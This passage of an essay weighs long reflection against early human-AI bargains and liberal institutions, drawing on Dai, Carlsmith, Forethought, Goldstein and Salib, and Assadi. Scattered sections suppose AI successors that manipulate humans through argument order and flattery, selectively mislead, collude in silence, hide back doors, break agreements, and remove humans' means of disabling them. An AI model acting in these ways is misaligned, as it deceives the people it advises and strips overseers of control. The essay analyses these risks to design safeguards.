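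Four of the human faults Dai describes bear directly on deep reflection. Humans are easy to manipulate through flattery, hero worship or philosophical arguments that only sound plausible. They are bad at philosophy, and they don't realise how bad. Dai's evidence for this overconfidence includes the collapsed cryptocurrency exchange FTX, several of whose leaders had meant to do good on an enormous scale. Humans also don't understand what philosophy is or how it makes progress, so they don't know how to repair the other faults even in principle.

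If Dai is right, speed could make matters worse. Developers train AI systems partly on what human evaluators approve of, so a system trained this way on philosophical arguments would learn to produce arguments that people find convincing. People who could not tell good philosophy from bad would not know whether the arguments were also good, and within a few years the system could convince them of a great deal.

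Commenters under Dai's post question parts of the diagnosis. One thinks FTX failed because of fraud and bad incentives, and that its failure is little evidence of philosophical overconfidence. Ord is very sympathetic to Dai's position but is not sure how to turn "humans are bad at philosophy" into a meaningful statement. The claim has some meaning if philosophical questions have answers. When a yes-or-no question divides philosophers evenly, half of them are wrong, and most of that half are probably confident and well read.

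Dai's argument is stronger against haste than for any particular length of reflection. His hope for humanity rests on the progress it has made over a very long time, and he calls that progress mysterious. If nobody knows why people's moral views improved, nobody knows whether the improvement needed centuries or only a very large number of conversations. Another commenter asks how we will know when humans are safe. Without an answer, a long self-correction could go on forever for the same reason a long reflection could.

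AI might also reduce some of these flaws. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe systems that check arguments as people read them and point out subtle attempts at manipulation, including by other AIs. They also cite an experiment in which short conversations with GPT-4, released in 2023, lowered people's confidence in various conspiracy theories by about 20 per cent, and the effect lasted a couple of months. This is encouraging, but it also shows how much a short conversation with a machine can change a person's beliefs.

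### Different routes to different values

Even people with none of these flaws might reach different conclusions if they learned the same things in a different order. One commenter under Dai's post asks whether someone who wants to solve ethics should start with world history, Western philosophy or Eastern philosophy. Whatever she reads first will affect how she reads the rest. Philosophers call a process *path-dependent* when its result depends on the steps taken to reach it.

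*On the limits of idealized values* (Joe Carlsmith, 2021) examines a problem for *idealizing subjectivism*, a popular view of ethics. On this view, what is valuable for a person is whatever she would value after some ideal process of reflection, usually one that gives her full information. Carlsmith argues that there are many such processes and that they may lead her to different values. If the view is correct, no independent truth can show which process is right.

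Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. This being wants to fill the world with tiny mirrored machines that carry out a computation. It can't explain to the present Carlsmith what is good about this, and can only compare it to happiness and abstract jazz. If Carlsmith went through the process that created this being, he would want the machines too. He still can't tell whether the being has discovered something precious or gone wrong, and he is tempted to ask for a world of happy puppies instead.

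Adelstein says that his proposal does not depend on morality being objective, because careful thought improves decisions either way. He is right about many decisions. Carlsmith thinks that none of his plausible better-informed selves would want to torture cats, so some conclusions hold however his reflection goes. But if well-informed people end up wanting different things, deep reflection would only bring them to the disagreement sooner. Carlsmith concludes that people partly create their values by choosing, and that no better-informed adviser can make the choice for them.

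Path dependence also allows manipulation without lies. Twenty arguments can be arranged in about 2.4 billion billion orders. An adviser that could predict a reader's reactions well might search for an order that led her to give up the most stars, while showing her only sound arguments.

It is hard to say when deliberation is still humanity's own. One test, which Carlsmith discussed with Carl Shulman, is whether the method of persuasion would have worked for any message. If a pattern of flashing pixels could make people believe anything, they should not trust what it makes them believe. But people also become attached to their home towns wherever they grow up, and few would call that brainwashing. The test can also miss harmful ideas that spread because of their content.

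A second test is whether people approve of the process afterwards. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods but turns altruists into egoists, and whose readers are all glad they read it. Successful brainwashing would pass this test too, so approval afterwards counts for little by itself.

Several conditions together make a better test of deep reflection. Humans should approve of the method beforehand. Bad arguments should tend to fail. No single party should control what people hear or in what order. Afterwards, people should be able to explain their conclusions without the adviser's help, and should still be able to change their minds. A thirty-year reflection could meet these conditions while a ten-thousand-year one violated them. A very short reflection would have trouble with the last two, because people need time to absorb an argument and to discover that they no longer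 believe it.

### Values that people have to try out

A commenter on *For A Deep Reflection* objects that long reasoning without evidence is dangerous, in ethics as elsewhere, because every step might contain a mistake. If each step is 99 per cent reliable, an argument of 100 steps has about a 37 per cent chance of containing no error, and one of 1,000 steps has about a 1 in 23,000 chance. AI would make very long arguments easy to produce, so people would need to check them against experience more often.

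In ethics, gaining experience often means living with the result of a choice. A commenter under *The Long (Self-)Correction* describes a high school student who is sure she wants to be a doctor. She trains for more than ten years, starts work and finds within a month that she hates it. She can still change careers, but if a civilisation decides that happiness is all that matters and turns everything, including itself, into hedonium, nobody will be left to notice the mistake.

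Some of this experience is very hard to hurry. Nobody can find out in five years whether people still enjoy life when they are 500. Digital people who lived a thousand times faster could find out in six months, but whether humans should become digital is one of the questions under discussion. Those who volunteered to become digital might also differ from everybody else, and a failed experiment could harm them.

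Carlsmith considers an extreme version of this in *On the limits of idealized values*. He imagines a ghost copy of himself that can multiply, alter itself and build a whole civilisation before reporting back on what it values. He would trust its early reports but lose confidence as the ghosts became stranger, and eventually he would have to decide for himself how much to defer to them. If humans sent fast digital delegates to do 10,000 years of reflection in ten, they might receive a report they could neither understand nor check.

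The reader's objection doesn't fully support their conclusion that humans should reflect while they expand and should not delay expansion much. People could try a hundred ways of life in ten star systems and leave billions of other systems alone. The student's mistake was to commit ten years before she had spent any time in a hospital, and a few weeks of work experience might have been enough to warn her.

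### When the adviser wants the stars

Successors who helped humans reflect would have a conflict of interest if they wanted for themselves the stars reserved for the outcome. They would gain from a quick answer, and most of all from the answer that humans need very little. They should not be humanity's only advisers, just as a person who hopes to buy a house should not be the seller's only adviser.

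Ord, who pictured the reflection as coming before superintelligence, avoids the problem by relying on narrow tools such as theorem provers, which have no stake in who gets the galaxies. Where successors already exist, humans could still use such tools for part of the work, along with older AI systems that have no claim to the stars. But these might not be able to stop successors who wanted to mislead people.

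*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that AI systems could earn trust by building a record on questions whose answers people can check, and that this trust might carry over to more controversial questions. This works best when the advisers have nothing at stake. Successors with a stake in the stars could answer honestly about mathematics and medicine for a century and mislead people only about the stars. MacAskill and Moorhouse also want developers to settle the character of AI advisers early, since an adviser could flatter its users or encourage them to question their own views. Humans can settle this while they still build the advisers, but it would be much harder once successors built one another.

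Rival advisers would help if they were independent. Suppose each of five advisers has a 60 per cent chance of noticing a misleading argument and reporting it. If those chances are independent, at least one adviser will report it 99 per cent of the time. If they all learned from the same material and miss the same things, five are no better than one. Five that all want the reserve released might be worse, because they would share a reason to keep quiet. Humans could promise a reward, perhaps a few stars, to any adviser that exposed an error in another's case, but advisers would then also have a motive to invent errors.

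Humans also need a right to refuse a conclusion without refuting it. When one side argues much better than the other, winning the argument is weak evidence of being right, just as a chess grandmaster could beat most people from a losing position. People might use this right to ignore uncomfortable truths. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that people who know how persuasive AI can be may stop listening to any new argument. Refusal could also bring back the permanent veto that Hanson fears, though releasing reserved stars gradually by default would limit the harm.

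Slow adoption protects humans against mistakes as well as manipulation. They could use AI to reach a provisional conclusion in five years, let some towns live by it for thirty, and hold two votes a generation apart before doing anything irreversible. A conclusion that depended on clever timing or a passing enthusiasm would have time to lose its appeal. Successors who already had most of the universe to use would hardly notice a century's delay, so they would need a good reason to insist on a faster decision. But a century also gives a patient manipulator more time to work, so humans would need independent advice as well.

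Some communities could also reflect without AI, like the untreated group in a medical trial. They would preserve some of the variety in human blind spots that lets people correct one another. If they independently reached the same conclusion as everyone else decades later, it would be much less likely that AI advisers had produced it. If they reached a different one, nobody could be sure who was mistaken, because people who chose to live without AI would not be typical. But the disagreement would be a good reason to postpone anything irreversible and find out where the two groups' reasoning diverged.

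Such communities would be hard to keep separate. Their members would trade with their neighbours, read books from outside and hear about the advisers' conclusions. Their children would never have agreed to take part, and would need enough education to leave, as Feinberg wanted for Amish children. The communities would need enough outside contact to keep their children's futures open, but not so much that they stopped being an independent check.

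## Early agreements and liberal institutions as alternatives to waiting

In a long reflection of any length, humans think first and settle with their successors afterwards. Two arguments from 2026 cast doubt on that order. Forethought argues that some of the best bargains will disappear during the reflection. Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib argue that markets and elections can correct humanity's mistakes as they appear, without a special period of thought.

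### Bargains that depend on ignorance

A house can be insured against lightning only before lightning strikes it. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) applies this reasoning to the years before AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI with roughly the full range of human abilities), when nobody knows who will win and everybody can still share the risk of losing.

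Suppose that two parties each have an even chance of controlling everything, and that each values a share *x* of the universe at √*x*. The first galaxies then matter to them far more than the last. If they gamble, each expects

0.5 × √1 + 0.5 × √0 = 0.5.

If the two parties agree beforehand to split everything equally, each gets a utility of √0.5 ≈ 0.71 for certain. Each party's average share is half with or without the agreement, so the whole gain comes from removing the risk of ending up with nothing. Once one party has won, sharing would lower its utility from 1 to 0.71, and the loser has nothing to offer in return.

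The split need not be equal. A guaranteed quarter is worth √0.25 = 0.5, the same as the gamble, so both parties gain from any split that gives each more than a quarter.

Forethought's main example is a race between the United States and China, in which the winner would control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1. Each side values resources by their logarithm, so every tenfold increase is equally valuable. A 50% chance of winning is then worth only as much to each side as a guaranteed 100 units, while an equal split would give each 5,000.

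In the economics of wild land, a planner who waits for information never chooses worse on average. Here the information is about who will win, and it destroys the bargain. Let *p* be one party's chance of winning. With square-root values, that party will accept any share above *p*², and its rival any share above (1 − *p*)². What remains for them to divide is

1 − *p*² − (1 − *p*)² = 2*p*(1 − *p*).

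At even odds this surplus is half the universe. If news moves the odds to 90 to 10, the surplus falls to 18 per cent of the universe, whichever party the news favours. Forethought proves for its own example that delay never increases the expected surplus. The stronger side has some reason to hold out, but the weaker side, which has the most reason to hurry, can offer it enough of the surplus to make it agree now.

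### What successors might concede

The same formula gives the range of possible bargains between humans and successors.

| Chance that successors would win everything | Smallest share humans would accept | Largest share successors would concede |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 75% |
| 90% | 1% | 19% |
| 99% | 0.01% | About 2% |
| 99.9% | 0.0001% | About 0.2% |
| 100% | Nothing | Nothing |

If humans had a one in a thousand chance of keeping control, their successors would give up as much as 0.2 per cent of everything to remove that risk, or about 40 million of the 20 billion galaxies in Ord's estimate. Humans with no chance of keeping control would depend on their successors' goodwill, as they do in the opening offer of a solar system.

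Successors might not dislike risk in this way. If they valued every galaxy equally, they would concede at most a share of the galaxies equal to humanity's chance of winning, which is 10 per cent in the second row and 0.1 per cent in the fourth. A bargain would still be possible, because humans would accept a smaller share to be safe.

It is unclear who would sign an early agreement for the successors. Early AI systems might sign if they expected to become successors or to build them. Otherwise, governments and companies could agree among themselves that any AI they built must leave humanity a certain share, but the successors would then be held to an agreement they had not made.

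Humans who can still decide whether to build successors could also agree to delay building them. A commenter on finm's (2026) *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, a summary of the Forethought paper, says that if the United States and China can cooperate closely enough to make such a deal, they should agree not to build superintelligence until there is broad consensus that it is safe. This is close to Ord's plan. An early bargain over shares makes most sense if somebody is going to build successors anyway.

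### Fixing shares and leaving uses open

An agreement can settle who owns what without settling how it is used, or the reverse. Forethought suggests limiting early deals to ownership, though society might still forbid uses that harm others, such as building weapons.

| | Uses left open | Uses fixed |
|---|---|---|
| **Shares left open** | Everybody waits until the reflection ends | Nobody may convert inhabited planets into hedonium, whoever ends up owning them |
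| **Shares fixed** | Humans own a tenth and decide later what to do with it | Humans keep the Earth in roughly its current condition |

A tenth of the reachable universe is about two billion galaxies. Humans who owned it could become far greater minds in some galaxies and keep their villages in others, and they could take ten thousand years to decide. They would lose only the futures that need more than a tenth, or that need a say over the rest. An early agreement on these terms would rule out much less than a static reserve does, and it may rule out less than refusing any agreement, because humans who take that gamble and lose may keep nothing.

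Ownership keeps uses open only until the owners sell. In the 1990s the Russian government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Hyperinflation had made most people desperate and few of them understood shares, so they sold almost at once for trivial sums, and a small group of insiders became extremely rich. Humans could likewise sell most of their galaxies to successors within a year, for medicines and a comfortable house. Forethought suggests that nobody should be able to commit more than, say, 10 per cent of their eventual claim to early deals, which would leave the other 90 per cent until people had thought about it.

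### When the share proves too small

The size of an agreed share depends on what the signatories want when they sign. In Forethought's example, humans who value resources logarithmically would trade a 50 per cent chance of everything for any guaranteed share above 1 per cent. If they settled for just over 1 per cent, and their descendants came to value every galaxy equally after 800 years of reflection, the descendants would judge that their ancestors had given up a gamble worth half the universe for about a fiftieth of its value. Dislike of risk makes an early bargain attractive, but it also makes humans willing to accept a small share, and reflection might change that attitude.

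The parties could renegotiate in stages. The first deal might cover only resources likely to be useful within 20 years. The countries that signed the Antarctic Treaty in 1959 allowed for a review after 30 years, partly because they did not know what Antarctica's resources would be worth. But if one side has become much stronger by the review, the new terms will favour it, and both sides may race for a better position beforehand. Humans expect to be the weaker side at every later review, so renegotiating in stages gives up most of the insurance they would get from an early agreement.

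A clause could instead void the deal if a trusted arbiter later found that someone had badly misjudged it, given what people knew at the time. The arbiter would have to distinguish real misjudgement from ordinary regret, since the losing side of any insurance contract later wishes it had not signed. Humans whose values had changed would fall somewhere between the two. Successors could fairly reply that humans knew in advance that their values might change.

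Another remedy is to make humanity's share of resources depend on what people learn. Forethought gives the example of Ava, who thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a certain moral theory is true, in which case resources would do a hundred times as much good. Without a deal, she and Ben would each have 50 units. Ben promises her all of his if the theory proves true, and she promises him 6 of hers if it does not. The expected good that Ava can do rises from 545 to about 1,040, and Ben's expected holding rises from 50 to 50.4. Humans and successors could similarly agree on 5 per cent for humans, rising to 15 per cent if reflection revealed an excellent use for more. Each side would have a strong motive to influence the finding, so the agreement would need an arbiter that neither side controls. Forethought hopes that an AI model could do the job if both parties chose the model, the tests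 it must pass and the wording of the question in advance.

In a comment on finm's post, Owen Cotton-Barratt asks why, if people can trust wiser minds to void a bad deal, they shouldn't write down only the general principles of exchange and let those minds work out fair terms. This would remove the danger that humans name too small a number. But if the wiser minds are the successors, they would be deciding how much they owe humans.

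### Who would enforce the bargain

Successors who have won would gain a great deal by breaking their promise. Forethought considers having both sides grow at the same pace, each ready to retaliate against the other's small breaches. This works only if each can see what the other is doing, no single breach is decisive, and both care enough about future cooperation. Similarly, American and Soviet negotiators limited missile defences because each side was less likely to attack while it remained vulnerable to retaliation. Successors will outgrow humans by definition, so humans could keep the balance only by holding some means of disabling them, which successors would want to remove.

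The two sides could also jointly build an independent enforcer, run by AI systems that both had inspected. Guive Assadi, in *The case for AI property rights*, warns that one party might hide a back door in such a system, and that the less sophisticated party might be unable to inspect it properly. Humans would therefore have to build the enforcer early, while they could still understand it. It would also need enough power to restrain successors everywhere, which would make it much like the world government that Hanson fears.

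One commenter on finm's post suggests that the United States and China build a single superintelligence that acts for both, so that there are no rival camps to fight or race. If humans and their successors did the same, nobody would need to police a boundary between them, but the outcome would depend on designing one mind correctly.

Assadi offers a more hopeful reason why successors might keep a bargain. He asks why the other 49 American states do not seize Alaska's wealth of about a trillion dollars, since they could change the law and would easily win a war. He answers mainly that everyone would then fear being next, and people who expect to lose their property stop working and investing. If AIs own property too, they each have the same reason to leave human property alone, even when humans no longer do any useful work.

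In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), the interviewer Daniel Filan objects that AIs could take everything from those who produce nothing while keeping property secure among themselves. Assadi replies that today's useful AI will eventually be obsolete and will then want to keep its savings. The reply is good if AI keeps improving and old systems can't upgrade themselves. The historical evidence for it is mixed. American slaveholders enjoyed secure property for generations while the people they enslaved had almost none, so a clear line between groups can hold for a long time. Assadi thinks the line between humans and AIs would be more dangerous if a powerful society of AIs appeared suddenly, as British settlers did in Tasmania, than if many kinds of AI gradually joined a mixed economy.

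Even if Assadi is right, successors would be protecting only what humans already own. Taking a galaxy from its human owner would alarm every other owner, but nobody would be alarmed if a successor settled an unclaimed galaxy that humans might have wanted in 800 years. Humans who expect to rely on respect for property therefore have a reason to turn their claim into ownership early, even if they don't yet know what they will do with it.

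### The case for liberalism without a pause

In *Liberalism Forever*, Goldstein and Salib defend what they call long-term liberalism, by which they mean the institutions of markets under democratic government. (Schmidt uses the same name for the view that future people's freedom matters greatly.) They ask whether each standard argument for these institutions would still hold with advanced AI, explosive growth and the settlement of space.

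They conclude that most would. Markets would still draw out knowledge that people can't put into words, because people reveal it when they decide whether to trade at a given price. They would also still reward invention, and easier bargaining might make them work better than they do now. The argument that many voters judge better than a few would weaken, since technology could make individual predictions very accurate. But leaders who need support from a large part of the population would still win it more cheaply with roads and schools than with private gifts.

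The argument that competes most directly with a long reflection is that democracies can correct their errors. Voters can remove whoever is in charge when they notice things going badly, even if they don't know which policy is best. The losers accept the result because they may win next time, so no policy is final. Goldstein and Salib think the ability to correct errors will matter more in the far future, when uncertainty will be greater and a long-lived dictator could entrench a mistake for longer.

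Goldstein and Salib suspect that a long reflection would need illiberal rules. At 3 per cent annual growth, the economy would be several hundred times larger after 200 years, so people who wanted to spend those two centuries preparing for the change would first have to prevent it. If proponents only want society to keep debating its values, Goldstein and Salib ask what the proposal adds, since liberal societies have been doing that for centuries. Ord can answer that he wants this messy debate to continue and would hold back only a few radical steps. The disagreement is then about whether to restrict superintelligence and the settlement of space. Goldstein and Salib would hand out property rights in space in medium-sized bundles, even to whoever arrives first, and let trade move resources to the people who value them most. They note that Standard Oil and U.S. Steel once led their industries,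 but neither dominates the world market today.

Goldstein and Salib also question MacAskill's formal definition of viatopia, a society whose expected value is at least half that of the best feasible outcome. Suppose a well-meaning group could seize power with a 20 per cent chance of reaching that level, while liberal institutions would certainly reach 45 per cent of the best feasible value. The coup has an expected value of 10 per cent, but it alone offers a chance of viatopia. Goldstein and Salib would choose the liberal course, because they want the institutions that do best on average.

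Liberal institutions are much better at correcting mistakes that hurt and that people can still undo. Voters remove governments when things go badly, but a comfortable settlement that rules out most of humanity's possible futures may look like a success for centuries. Once somebody notices the loss, a new government can't restore a star that successors dismantled 500 years earlier.

### How Goldstein and Salib answer the fear of lock-in

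Goldstein and Salib give two replies to the fear that one set of values could become permanent. First, the best-known argument for this danger, by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, assumes a single institution that nobody can challenge militarily or economically. No such institution has ever existed, and elections, separated powers and individual rights are meant to prevent one. Second, Goldstein and Salib see no reason why groups in a liberal society would agree to create one.

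This is a fair point about values, but an allocation can become permanent without any dominant institution. If star systems are much easier to defend than to attack, thousands of independent owners could each keep what they have forever. Successors could also collectively dominate humans while competing fiercely among themselves.

Their second reply is that locked-in values might do little harm, since markets serve selfish people well too. The theorems behind this reply measure welfare by how well people's preferences are satisfied, and Goldstein and Salib concede that lock-in is more worrying if welfare depends on something else. The choice of measure is crucial to humanity's claim. If successors spent two generations teaching humans to want only a small, quiet solar system, the market would supply that, and this measure would show no loss of welfare.

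### Successors as owners and voters

Goldstein and Salib recommend legal rights and duties for AIs with goals of their own, a case they made in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein 2026). They argue that under present law humans and AIs face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by destroying or permanently disempowering the other, whatever the other does. If AIs could make contracts, own property and sue for damages, both sides could trade repeatedly on a small scale and would have something to lose by fighting. Assadi points out that this assumes AIs will want to buy human labour. *Liberalism Forever* gives some reasons why they might, but also says that human wages could fall if the resources that limit AI work were the same ones that keep humans alive.

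Voting is harder, because AIs are easy to copy. With ten billion humans and 10<sup>19</sup> successors, one vote each would leave humans with a billionth of the total. Anyone rich enough could also buy an election by running many copies of a loyal AI. Goldstein and Salib would consider denying the vote to AIs that only follow a human's orders, capping AIs' combined share of votes, limiting how fast they reproduce, or requiring random variation in the political views of new AIs. They would put many such rules into a constitution so that an ordinary majority could not change them. In an interview with Forethought, they say they would rather extend the vote to AIs that have values of their own than hand decisions to a superintelligence.

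A cap on the successors' share of the vote protects humans by making individual votes very unequal. If successors outnumbered humans a billion to one and together had half the votes, one human vote would count as much as a billion of theirs. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) describes Emma, an imagined AI whose mind resembles an ordinary adult's, and argues that she would seem to have the same kind of interest as anyone else in shaping the rules she lives under. Successors like Emma would have a serious complaint about the cap. Humans could meet part of it by using their extra votes only to protect their own share and their right to reopen the settlement, leaving successors to govern everything else.

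### Could a small, poor minority change course?

Suppose humans are a billionth of all voters, own only the solar system, and decide in 800 years that they want a thousand more stars. In a market they would have to buy the stars, and successors would probably outbid them. Goldstein and Salib's usual remedy for unequal wealth is to tax the rich and give to the poor. They expect this to happen when AI takes people's jobs, because most voters will then demand it. But if humans are a billionth of the voters, their demand may have no effect.

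A larger share of resources would not make humans safe either. Goldstein and Salib observe that if one company owned all the AI labour, a democratic majority could easily expropriate it and share out the proceeds. Humans would be in that company's position if they owned a tenth of the universe but had a billionth of the votes. If owners protect one another, as Assadi argues, that might keep humans safe, but so might a simple rule that no majority can take their share.

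A small group can still have influence if the others disagree. Suppose a parliament of 100 has 10 human members and two successor parties with 46 and 44. Any two of the three can form a majority, so the humans have as much bargaining power as either successor party. If the successor parties have 55 and 35, the humans have none. Even with the 46–44 split, both successor parties would gain from refusing to give up a thousand stars, and they could outvote the humans 90 to 10.

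*Liberalism Forever* also argues that elites grant the vote because they fear revolution, and because a tax they could cancel next year would not reassure the poor. Humans who could no longer threaten their successors would have lost this leverage. Goldstein and Salib think that cheap, powerful weapons may keep rulers afraid of their citizens, but those citizens might well be other AIs. In their interview with Forethought, they accept that loyal AI officials and soldiers could make autocracy more competitive, because a ruler would no longer need human supporters. Rose Hadshar, a Forethought researcher quoted by Qureshi, doubts that checks and balances developed over centuries at human speed will carry over to AI.

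Humans in this position could change course only if somebody had protected their share, their votes and their right to ask for more before they became a minority. Liberal institutions would then depend on an early agreement, a constitution that both sides made while neither was sure of winning.

Some terms of such a constitution should last longer than others. *how to make the future better* recommends that major new institutions lapse unless their members renew them, and gives the example of Intelsat, the international satellite organisation, which began under interim agreements. Letting every term expire would favour successors, who will be stronger at each renewal. Humans should want to keep their guaranteed share and protected votes until they choose to give them up, but should want any ban on asking for more to lapse unless both sides renew it. Successors would probably concede a smaller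 share if the ban could lapse, and humans who do not yet know what they will want may accept the smaller share.
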